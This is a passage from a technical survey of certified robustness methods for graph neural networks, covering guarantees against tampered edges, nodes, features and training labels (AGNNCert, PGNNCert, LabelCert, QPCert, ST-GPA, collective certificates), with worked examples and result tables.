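It replaces each link with two directed edges, one in each direction, and assigns each edge to a part according to the node it starts from, so only one group of nodes can send messages in each part. A fake node can therefore influence only the part that contains its outgoing edges, however many it has. The same holds for an existing node whose features the attacker rewrites, unless that node is the target, whose features every part uses. Eight fake nodes with any number of links now can't change the winner of the 32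 to 15 vote.

Li and Wang report a certified accuracy of about 70% for node classification at a perturbation size of 200 with either split. With the edge split, every edge attached to a node that the attacker adds, deletes or alters counts toward the 200. With the node split, each such node counts once. AGNNCert with the node split clearly outperformed node-aware smoothing against injected nodes.

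To survive 200 changed votes, a prediction needs a lead of at least 400 votes, and so at least 400 parts. A target with fewer than 200 links has no neighbours in most of those parts, so its own features determine the result. The guarantee is valid and very strong, but the graph can do little to improve the prediction.

The method also works on very large graphs. Lai and colleagues ran it with 100 parts on a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products. The edge split had an accuracy of 84.2% without an attack and a certified accuracy of 83.0% at 30 changes. The node split had 83.5% in both cases. Training took nearly an hour, and classifying the test nodes took about two and a half minutes. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) applies the same hashing to the training graphs, so an attacker who alters them before training can corrupt only some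 of the voting classifiers.

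## What can be guaranteed when the training graph was tampered with?

Most certificates so far hold for a network whose weights are already fixed. A guarantee against poisoning has to hold for every network that training could produce from any allowed version of the data. Checking only the target's neighbourhood is no longer enough, because a false edge elsewhere in the graph can change the weights and therefore the target's score, as it did with Metattack.

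Checking every possible version of the training data is infeasible, even if only the labels can change. With the usual 140 labelled papers on Cora, there are about 3 × 10¹² ways to mislabel five of them, and each would need its own training run. One way around this is to replace the training run with a formula simple enough to optimise over. The other is to train many networks on separate parts of the data, so that each change affects only one network.

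### Replacing the training run with a formula

A training step on one labelled node also moves the scores of other nodes, because all nodes share the same weights. The neural tangent kernel measures how strongly:

κ(i, j) = average over random starting weights of ⟨∇f(i), ∇f(j)⟩

Here ∇f(i) is the gradient of node i's score with respect to all the weights, and the brackets denote the inner product. If κ(i, j) is large, training on node i moves node j's score a lot. In the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, the kernel stays constant during training and depends only on the graph and the features, so one can compute it without training the network.

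Take two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, and a loss that penalises a labelled node when its score times its label is below 1 (the soft-margin loss). An infinitely wide network trained this way makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, with

score(t) = Σ_i y_i β_i κ(t, i)

The sum runs over the labelled nodes, and β_i is node i's influence, which lies between 0 and a cap C. Training only has to find the influences. At the optimum, β_i is 0 if y_i × score(i) is above 1, C if y_i × score(i) is below 1, and any value from 0 to C if y_i × score(i) is exactly 1.

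### Exact answers for flipped labels

Flipping a label changes y_i but not the kernel. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* uses this in its method, LabelCert, which writes the rule for the influences as constraints and so merges the attacker's search and the training run into a single problem. Each labelled node needs three yes/no switches, one for its label and two for whether its influence is at 0 or at C. Every remaining product multiplies a switch by a bounded number, so the result is an exact mixed-integer program, as it was for edge switches.

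Many of the tests used only the two largest classes of a graph. Cora-ML had ten labelled nodes per class, so a 5% budget meant one flipped label. Under that budget, APPNP had a certified accuracy of 79.1%, GraphSAGE 52.8%, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which uses only each node's own features, 22.7%. With four flipped labels, none of the networks had any certified predictions. Because the certificate is exact, this means that for every node, some choice of four false labels changes its predicted class.

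But an attacker can poison the training labels only once, and the worst four false labels for one node are not the worst for another. LabelCert therefore has a collective version, which finds the one set of false labels that changes the most predictions among 50 random test nodes. The table shows the share of predictions that this worst set leaves unchanged, whether or not those predictions are correct.

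| Network | Cora-ML, 5% | Cora-ML, 10% | Cora-ML, 15% | Citeseer, 5% | Citeseer, 10% | Citeseer, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% | 65.6% | 50.0% | 41.6% |
| GCN without ReLU | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% | 69.2% | 50.4% | 41.2% |
| APPNP | 89.6% | 62.4% | 45.6% | 69.6% | 50.8% | 39.2% |
| MLP | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 65.2% | 43.2% | 41.2% |

Using the graph generally helps against false labels, at least for small budgets. On Cora-ML, more than 40% of the graph networks' predictions survive a 20% budget, at which the certificates for single nodes all fail. The share hardly falls between budgets of 15% and 30%, and the paper does not settle the cause. It is possibly because the worst labels push nearly all nodes into one class. Nodes that the network had already assigned to that class would keep their prediction, and with two classes these could easily be 40% to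 50% of all nodes.

The solver's running time can grow exponentially with the number of switches, which limits LabelCert to graphs with at most 100 to 200 labelled nodes. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, remove this obstacle by making the cap C small. If

Σ_j |κ(i, j)| ≤ 1/C for every labelled node i

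then no labelled node's score can exceed 1, and every influence equals C whatever the labels are. The prediction becomes a weighted vote of the labels, with κ(t, i) as the weights.

Suppose four labelled nodes of class +1 have weights 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 for the target, and two of class −1 have weights 0.3 and 0.2. The target's score is 1.6 − 0.5 = 1.1. Flipping a +1 label subtracts twice its weight, so the attacker starts with the largest. One flip lowers the score to 0.1 and a second lowers it to −0.7, which changes the predicted class, so the target's certified radius is exactly one flip. Computing the radius requires sorting the weights but no solver.

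This method certified some predictions on the image dataset CIFAR-10 against up to 1,000 flipped labels out of 50,000, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues did not test it on graphs. A small C can also reduce accuracy on clean data.

The other limitation is that the formula assumes an infinitely wide network. If the narrowest layer of a real network has w units, its scores differ from the formula's by an amount of order ln w/√w, with high probability. This term is 0.61 for the 32 hidden units of a typical GCN and 0.09 for 10,000 units, in each case multiplied by an unspecified constant. For an ordinary GCN, LabelCert is therefore more useful for comparing designs than as a guarantee.

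### When the attacker rewrites features

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) first developed the kernel approach, for attackers who alter node features before training. Its method, QPCert, is harder to make exact because altered features change the kernel.

The features enter the kernel through inner products of the nodes' feature vectors. If the attacker may shift each number in node i's vector by up to δ, the inner product with a clean node j's vector changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values in j's vector. If j's vector is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and δ = 0.1, the change is at most 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1. Applying these limits to the kernel's formula gives a range for each kernel entry.

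The score then contains products of two continuous unknowns, an influence and a kernel entry, so QPCert has to relax them. If an entry lies between 0.3 and 0.4, an influence of 0.5 may contribute between 0.15 and 0.20. The relaxation lets each entry vary separately, although rewriting one paper changes all its kernel entries together, so QPCert cannot certify some safe nodes. When Gosch and colleagues attacked the same models, the certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under attack for small δ, but the gap widened as δ grew.

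QPCert also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both training nodes and the target node's features, so the target's kernel entries also get ranges. In every case, the user has to say which nodes are known to be clean.

The tests again used the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with ten labelled papers each, and represented each abstract by 384 numbers from a sentence encoder. Even when the attacker could alter all 20 labelled papers, QPCert certified some predictions, and every graph network had a higher certified accuracy than the MLP. An attacker who can alter only unlabelled papers cannot affect the MLP, because it never trains on them. Nearly all the graph networks still had a higher certified accuracy than the MLP for small and moderate changes. Networks that sum over neighbours, such as GraphSAGE, had the lowest certified accuracy, but this may partly reflect looser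 bounds for those designs.

For m labelled nodes, the program has 2m switches and (m + 1)² + 5m unknowns in total. This gives 541 unknowns with 20 labels and 20,581 with 140. Like LabelCert, QPCert suits node classification because few nodes are labelled, but it does not scale to large numbers of labels.

### One network per part of the data

Neither kernel method covers tampered edges, but voting can, and it works for networks of any width. PGNNCert, the method in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks*, splits the edges in the same two ways as AGNNCert but trains a separate network on each part, using all the labels for each network. A tampered edge can affect only the networks whose parts contain it, however badly it damages their training.

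The number of networks that a change can spoil depends on the split:

| Change before training | Edges split by both endpoints | Edges split by the node they start from |
|---|---|---|
| One edge added or deleted | 1 | 2 |
| One unlabelled node with nine links added or deleted | 9 | 1 |
| Features of one unlabelled node with nine links rewritten | 9 | 1 |

The last row is restricted to unlabelled nodes, although PGNNCert's theorem covers any node. The proof assumes that an altered node has no effect in parts where it has no links. But a labelled node is in the training loss of every part, even where it has no links, so changing its features can change every network. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* raises a similar objection and concludes that the feature guarantee holds only for classifying whole graphs.

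In the tests, splitting the graph into 50 parts reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML from 73% to 68% and on PubMed from 86% to 83% or 85%, depending on the split. Accuracy barely changed on Citeseer and on a graph of Amazon products. Against injected nodes with five links each, splitting by starting node gave better guarantees than node-aware smoothing.

On Cora-ML with 60 parts, 58.8% of the test nodes were correctly classified and certified against 25 changes. Metattack, allowed 40 changes, lowered accuracy only from 67.5% to 66.1%. This small drop shows little about the worst case, since Metattack designs its changes against a single GCN rather than a vote.

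### Too few labels and edges to share out

A vote among k networks can never certify more than k/2 changes, so a strong guarantee requires splitting the training data into many parts. Image datasets are large enough for this. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and splitting their labels among 1,000 networks gives a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flipped labels.

Citation graphs have far fewer labels. If 40% of the nodes in Cora-ML are labelled, 281 parts would have an average of four labels each, for seven classes. In another test, with 30% of the nodes labelled, even 80 parts reduced a GCN ensemble's accuracy to about 40%, compared with 79% for a GCN trained on all the labels. Each part had about ten labels, so if the classes were equally large, each part would be missing one or two of them on average.

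Edges run out just as quickly. Beyond about 30 parts, the ensemble was less accurate than an MLP.

The edge guarantee is useful only where its certified accuracy exceeds the ordinary accuracy of the MLP, since no edge change can affect an MLP. In a rerun on PGNNCert's own data splits, PGNNCert was below the MLP on every graph.

The published figures show this more clearly for some graphs than for others. On Cora-ML, PGNNCert's 68% is well below the later paper's 74% for its MLP. On PubMed, PGNNCert's figure is as high as 85%, while the MLP in the later paper's main tests reaches 73%, though on a different split of the data.

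### Invented labels and edges

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* proposes a remedy called ST-GPA, which fills in the missing labels and edges separately within each part. Against label flipping, each part keeps the whole graph, which the method assumes is clean, and about 1/k of the labels. It then works as follows:

1. Spread the part's few labels along the graph's edges, and give the 50 highest-scoring nodes of each class that class as a pseudo-label.
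2. Train a graph network on the real labels and pseudo-labels, and add its 50 most confident predictions per class as further pseudo-labels.
3. Train the part's final network on all of these.

Spreading labels along edges comes first because it requires no learning and works well when linked nodes share a class, whereas a network trained on only ten labels predicts poorly. On Cora-ML, this first step alone adds as many as 350 pseudo-labels to a part that began with about ten real ones.

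Against edge poisoning, each part keeps all the labels but only its own edges. ST-GPA trains a network on each part's sparse graph, then links the pairs of nodes that the network most confidently assigns to the same class. It adds as many as 20 times the number of edges in the original graph so that correct links outweigh wrong ones. It then trains a second network on the result.

The proof still holds because, after the split, pseudo-labeling and training in each part use only that part's own data and data the attacker cannot change. A false label may produce hundreds of false pseudo-labels, but they all stay in one part, and the vote already allows for that part's network being completely wrong. The proof would fail if parts shared their pseudo-labels, for example by using the whole ensemble's predictions, since one false label could then affect every network.

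The guarantee also requires deterministic training, so that a part with unchanged data always produces the same network. The attacker must not be able to influence how the data is split, so ST-GPA assigns labels and edges to parts by hashing the nodes' features, which are assumed to be clean.

### What ST-GPA certifies

The table shows the largest budget certified for any node in the main tests, and how little real data each network had.

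| Tampering | Graph | Parts | Upper limit on the certified radius | Real data per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Cora-ML | 80 | 40 labels (4.7%) | about 11 labels |
| Labels | PubMed | 500 | 250 labels (4.2%) | about 12 labels |
| Edges | Cora-ML | 800 | 400 edges (5.0%) | about 10 edges |
| Edges | PubMed | 800 | 400 edges (0.9%) | about 55 edges |
| Both | PubMed | 250 | 125 changes in total | about 24 labels and 177 edges |

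Across GCN, graph attention and APPNP ensembles, accuracy without an attack was about 80% for the label version, 76% for the edge version and 67% for both together. The label version is the clearest success, since plain splitting had reduced accuracy to half that of the label version. With 40 parts, the label version also raised the certified accuracy of a graph transformer on Cora-ML from 20% to over 70%.

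For edges, the improvement is smaller than it looks. The MLPs in the same paper don't use edges, so tampering with edges can't affect them, and they reach 68% to 74% on the four citation graphs. An ensemble that starts at about 76% soon falls to that level, where its guarantee offers no advantage over an MLP. However, ST-GPA stayed above the MLP over a range of budgets in the comparison on PGNNCert's data splits, with either 60 or 600 parts.

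The 67% for both kinds of tampering is below most of the MLPs' accuracy, but an MLP has no protection against false labels, so it is not a fair baseline here. The combined version works only on larger graphs. Small graphs have too few labels and edges to split into more than about ten parts, and hardly any certified accuracy remains after a single change.

A direct comparison with LabelCert is possible only in its small setting, two classes of Cora-ML with few labels. The table shows certified accuracy, with the standard deviation in brackets.

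| Method | 5% of labels flipped | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| ST-GPA | 66.5% (17.8) | 36.2% (1.4) |
| LabelCert | 68.7% (6.8) | 32.6% (2.0) |

A voting bound can beat an exact certificate because the two methods certify different classifiers, and the ensemble may be more robust than the single wide network. The 5% column shows no real difference, given a standard deviation of 17.8 points.

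ST-GPA relies on homophily both to spread labels and to create edges. In tests on synthetic graphs, it began to help when about 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class, and it worked well above 70%. Creating edges is also slow on large graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, one part takes 68 seconds even if ST-GPA adds only as many edges as the graph already has, so 800 parts would take about 15 hours on one graphics card. The label version takes 41 seconds per part on the same graph and needs far fewer parts.

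Nobody knows how much the bound underestimates the ensemble's robustness. Edge changes designed with the Meta-PGD attack against a single GCN barely affected an ensemble of 800 networks, but nobody has yet built an attack on the ensemble itself. Such an attack would have to account for the split and for the training of every network.

### Counting the flips inside each part

The voting bound assumes that one false label is enough to change a network's vote, which is often far too pessimistic when there are few parts. EnsembleCert, a method by Mohgaonkar and colleagues, improves on this bound. It first certifies each network separately to find how many flipped labels it takes to move its vote to each other class. It then computes the fewest flipped labels an attacker would need to overturn the majority.

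Suppose 11 networks, each trained on its own part of the labels, vote 9 to 2. The ordinary bound certifies the result against three flipped labels, because a fourth could make the vote 5 to 6. If each of the nine networks needs five false labels in its part to change its vote, the attacker needs 20 to change four votes, and the certified radius rises from 3 to 19.

On CIFAR-10, this method certified a median of 219 flipped labels with ten parts and 173 with 1,000 parts. In several tests, a single network trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of network.

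Fewer parts would suit sparse graphs well. With ten parts instead of 80, each network on Cora-ML would have about 84 real labels instead of 11. However, Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested EnsembleCert only on images, and its main results again certify each part using the kernel of infinitely wide networks.

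## What does a certificate for one node tell its user?

A certificate for one node consists of a predicted class and a budget, for example "theory" and three deleted edges for a paper in a citation graph. It guarantees that the network will still predict "theory" for this paper after an attacker deletes any three edges. The prediction may still be wrong, and a real attacker may delete more than three edges. Nearly all of Nettack's effective changes were insertions, so a certificate for deletions covers the changes that an attacker is least likely to make.

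Most certificates also apply only to the graph and weights that the defender checked. If an edge near the paper disappears without an attack, the certificate still covers two more deletions, because it allows three in total. Adding a citation nearby or retraining the network voids the certificate. On a platform whose graph changes every hour, the defender would have to keep recomputing the certificates.

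### Safe from change, but possibly wrong

Suppose a network classifies ten papers and gets eight right. The defender can certify six of the ten predictions against up to three deletions, but one of those six is wrong. The certified ratio is 60% and the certified accuracy is 50%, so the network still gets at least five papers right after any attack within the budget. The certificate also guarantees that the wrong prediction won't change. Similarly, if a fraud detector classifies a fraudster as an honest user, the defender may be able to certify that prediction.

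A network that labels every paper "theory" has a certified ratio of 100% at any budget. Its certified accuracy is only the share of papers that are about theory, so a high certified ratio means little unless certified accuracy is reported too.

### The classifier that has the guarantee

Randomised smoothing guarantees only the majority vote over many runs of the network, so a platform that classifies accounts with a single run has no guarantee for the answers it uses. Similarly, a certificate for an ensemble trained on separate parts of the data does not cover the answer of any one member. A certificate that assumes an infinitely wide network does not cover the finite network a platform runs.

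In Scholten and colleagues' message-interception method, the smoothed classifier can also abstain when the sampled votes for the top two classes are too close. At 99% confidence per node, certifying all 2,810 nodes of Cora-ML's largest component could produce up to 28 false certificates on average. Chen, Marussy and colleagues, who developed the polyhedra bounds for word changes, argue that users usually want an absolute guarantee for the original network.

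### Between the proof and the best attack

Suppose the best proof guarantees that a paper's predicted class withstands any four changed words, and the best known attack needs nine to change it. The paper's true radius is then somewhere between four and eight, so its robustness at a budget of six is undecided. A cautious user should treat it as unprotected at that budget, though nobody has shown that it is vulnerable.

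Chen, Marussy and colleagues measured this gap for word changes on ordinarily trained GCNs. They added up the share of undecided nodes at every budget from 1 to 50 words. Dividing their totals by 50 gives the average share:

| Method | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual bounds from 2019, original code | 6.6% | 12.5% | 19.2% |
| Dual bounds from 2019, corrected code | 3.6% | 9.0% | 11.6% |
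| Polyhedra | 3.6% | 8.8% | 11.9% |

The biggest improvement came from fixing a fault in the 2019 code's attack search. The proofs stayed the same, but the corrected code found working attacks on many nodes previously classed as undecided, so some of the undecided nodes in the original 2019 results were probably vulnerable.

The polyhedra method certified barely more nodes than the dual bounds. At ten changed words, it certified 55.2% of nodes on Cora-ML, compared with 55.0%, and 13.6% on PubMed, compared with 12.9%. It also brought no gain in robust training. Its main advantage is speed. The two methods certify slightly different sets of nodes, so running both certifies a few more nodes than either alone.

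The averages understate the gap at medium budgets. Most nodes have a certificate at a budget of one changed word, and most have a known attack at fifty, so the nodes with neither are concentrated at budgets in between.

For edge deletions in small networks, exact methods such as the search by Lu and colleagues have almost closed the gap.

### When the edit changes the right answer

Robustness tests assume that a small change doesn't alter a node's true class. People can check this for images by looking, but it is much harder to check for graphs, where many nodes have so few links that a handful of edits can replace their whole neighbourhood.

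In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues tested this assumption on synthetic graphs, where they could compute the most likely class of every node. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't, which gives about the same mix of links as in Cora. The features come from two overlapping bell curves, and a number K sets the distance between their centres.

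Same-class links are 0.63/0.15 = 4.2 times as likely as links to the other class, so each link multiplies the odds of the neighbour's class by about 4.2. For a node with two same-class links and typical features at K = 1, which favour its class by 1.65 to 1, the odds for its class are 1.65 × 4.2² = 29 to 1. Each added link to the other class divides these odds by 4.2, so they fall to 6.9 after one link, 1.65 after two and 0.39 after three. After the third link, the other class is more likely, and a perfect classifier would change its prediction.

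The table shows how often this happens when the attacker links a node to others of the opposite class. The accuracy columns give the highest accuracy any classifier could achieve.

| K | Best accuracy, features only | Best accuracy, features and edges | Class changes after 1 link | After 3 links | After degree + 2 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0% | 90.3% | 11.2% | 53.8% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
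| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

The last column uses the budget from Nettack's main experiment. Where the edges matter for classification, that budget changes the most likely class of most nodes, so many of the predictions counted as errors would be correct. A certificate at that budget would prove that the network gives the wrong answer on some of the altered graphs.

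Gosch, Sturm and colleagues call it over-robustness when a model keeps its prediction after a node's true class has changed. They measured how many changes to the graph a prediction survives relative to the node's degree, and what share of that robustness lies beyond the point where the true class changes. For a GCN at K = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's degree, the share was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the opposite-class nodes with the most similar features, and 11.4% under Nettack.

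All the graph networks tested were over-robust where the edges mattered. Combining the GCN with label propagation lowered the over-robust share from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing accuracy. Accounting for over-robustness did not change robustness rankings based on strong attacks, but it could greatly change those based on weak attacks.

Nobody can compute the true class this way on real graphs, so Gosch, Sturm and colleagues could show only that most GCN predictions on Cora-ML survive more weak changes than the node has links. Predictions for papers with one link survived a median of over ten such changes. However, optimised attacks in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues flipped most one-link targets on Cora. The same prediction can therefore be too sensitive to a few well-chosen edges and not sensitive enough to ten others.

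A certified radius of ten is unusual for a paper with only one link, because the certificate must hold even against the most damaging choice of edges. It suggests either that the paper's words are enough to determine its class or that the network hardly uses the edges. The large radius is justified in the first case, but in the second, a network that uses only the words would give the same protection.

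Over-robustness matters less when an attacker only adds false links. The calculation treats every link as genuine, but a false citation doesn't change what a paper is about, and a fraudster with fake friends is still a fraudster. The user therefore wants a prediction that survives many such links. Over-robustness does harm when the node itself has changed. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues give the example of an attacker who takes over a genuine account and hopes that its past will hide the new behaviour.

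For a newly added node, the most accurate classifier possible can be proved to be perfectly robust if the definition of robustness accounts for changes in the node's true class. Under the usual definition, that classifier need not be perfectly robust, but a classifier that ignores its input always is.

### Giving edits different prices

An ordinary budget counts each inserted or deleted edge as one change. When insertions and deletions have different weights, as in the extension by Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, a certificate covers every combination of edits whose total weight is within the budget.

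Take the earlier smoothing example, in which the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and adds none, and 90% of the copies vote for the predicted class. If every edit costs 1, the certificate covers a budget of only 2, because three insertions could overturn the vote. Suppose instead that an insertion costs 3, perhaps because another user has to accept the link. The certificate then covers a budget of 7:

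| Most the attacker can afford with 7 | Guaranteed share of the vote |
|---|---|
| 7 deletions | 0.52 |
| 1 insertion and 4 deletions | 0.60 |
| 2 insertions and 1 deletion | 0.56 |

Both cases use the same network and votes and differ only in the assumption about the attacker, so the larger number is only as reliable as the evidence that an insertion is three times as hard. That assumption also covers only the attacker's effort, and an edit that takes little effort may still change the node's true class. Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann note that the true class is usually unknown, so researchers can test whether an edit changes it only on simple synthetic data or with human judges.

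### One altered graph for all nodes

Suppose three papers lie in separate parts of a citation graph, and two changes near any one of them would change its predicted class. With a budget of two changes, none of the three can be certified. But an attacker limited to two changes in total can flip only one paper, so at least two keep their predicted class. Counting individually certified nodes misses this, because each node is checked against its own worst-case graph rather than one graph shared by all nodes.

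Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, count how many predictions survive any single altered graph. Their method builds on ordinary certificates:

1. For each node, find the smallest budget at which its own certificate fails.
2. Distribute the attacker's total budget over the graph. For each node, count only the changes that can reach it, which for a two-layer network are those within two hops.
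3. Treat a node as flipped once this count reaches the limit from step 1, and find the distribution that flips the most nodes.

The remaining nodes are all safe at the same time. The exact search is slow on large graphs, so the method usually allows fractional changes and partly flipped nodes. In the example, a budget of three would then flip 1.5 papers and leave 1.5 unchanged. The actual number of unchanged papers must be whole, so at least two keep their predicted class.

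Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues summarise each method by its average budget, with each budget weighted by the share of nodes certified at it. For word deletions on Citeseer with a smoothed GCN, the average rose from 7.18 with separate certificates to 351.73 with a collective certificate. For word additions with the 2019 dual bounds, it rose from 17.12 to 971.36. Chen, Marussy and colleagues found the same pattern on Citeseer, where separate certificates covered no nodes beyond 150 changed words, while the collective certificate still covered some at 1,000.

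The collective budgets are large partly because they count changes across the whole graph. A budget of 352 deleted words is about one for every six papers, while a budget of seven for a single node allows all seven deletions in that node's neighbourhood. The collective result also gives only the number of safe nodes, not which ones they are. A platform can learn that at least 80% of its predictions will hold, but the owner of one account still needs a certificate for that account.

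Extra limits on the attacker also help. Allowing at most one edge deletion per node more than doubled the certified share on Cora-ML at a total of 1,000 deletions. The collective certificate's main weakness is edge insertions, because an attacker who can add edges can bring any node within two hops of any other. Every change could then affect every node, so it is no better than separate certificates.

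Lai, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks*, avoid this problem for fake nodes by limiting how many links each one can have. They use node-aware smoothing and assume that a single message from a fake node can change a prediction. The table shows the share of 100 correctly classified targets that stay safe when the noise deletes 90% of the edges and 80% of the nodes. Each fake node may have up to four links on Citeseer and six on Cora-ML.

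| Graph | Certificate | 20 fake nodes | 50 | 100 | 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | Separate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Collective | 97.0% | 93.0% | 86.2% | 81.2% |
| Cora-ML | Separate | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Collective | 95.0% | 89.4% | 80.0% | 72.6% |

The sudden fall from 100% to 0% follows from the probability that a fake neighbour's message gets through, which is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If 20 fake nodes all link to one target, at least one message arrives in 33% of the copies, and with 50 fake nodes, in 64%. Above 50%, which takes about 35 fake neighbours, even a unanimous vote can't certify the target.

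To reach that limit at several targets at once, the attacker has to divide the links among them. On Citeseer, 140 fake nodes with four links each have 560 links, enough to overwhelm about 16 targets. This leaves 84%, close to the 81.2% in the table.

With only 20 fake nodes, the separate certificates do better, because the collective method counts partly flipped nodes against the defender. Both methods use the same votes, so a defender can compute both and keep the better result. The percentages also depend on the number of targets, and the collective method's advantage was larger when every node in the graph was a target.

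### The certificates side by side

In the table, an "exact" method decides every node if it finishes, while a "conservative" method may fail to certify a safe node. A "certain" guarantee has no sampling error. The last column names a large graph from each method's tests.

| Certificate | Networks covered | Changes covered | Attack | Bound | Guarantee | Test graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual and polyhedra bounds | GCN | Words | Evasion | Conservative | Certain | PubMed, 19,717 nodes |
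| Policy iteration | PageRank networks | Edges | Evasion | Exact for local budgets, conservative with a global one | Certain | Citeseer, 3,312 |
| Branch and bound | GCN | Edge deletions | Evasion | Conservative | Certain | Cora-ML, 2,995 |
| Solvers and searches (Hojny and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, Lu and colleagues) | Networks with sum aggregation, in some tools also mean and maximum | Edges on a given list, in one tool also features | Evasion | Exact | Certain | Yelp, 45,954 |
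| Smoothing over edges or words (Wang and colleagues, Bojchevski and colleagues) | Any | Edges, words | Evasion | Conservative | Probabilistic | PubMed, 19,717 |
| Message interception (Scholten and colleagues) | Any message-passing network | All features of a few nodes | Evasion | Conservative | Probabilistic | Cora-ML, 2,810 |
| Collective certificate for fake nodes (Lai and colleagues) | Any message-passing network | Injected nodes | Evasion | Conservative | Probabilistic | Cora-ML, 2,810 |
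| Collective certificate from single-node ones (Schuchardt and colleagues) | Depends on the certificates it combines | Words, edge deletions | Evasion | Conservative | Depends on the certificates it combines | PubMed, 19,717 |
| Vote over parts of the graph (AGNNCert) | Any | Edges, nodes, features | Evasion | Conservative | Certain | Amazon products, 2.4 million |
| Kernel formulas (LabelCert, QPCert) | Infinitely wide networks | Labels or features | Poisoning | Exact for labels, conservative for features | Certain | Two classes of Cora-ML |
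| Vote over parts of the training data (PGNNCert, ST-GPA) | Any | Edges, in ST-GPA also labels | Poisoning | Conservative | Certain | PubMed, 19,717 |
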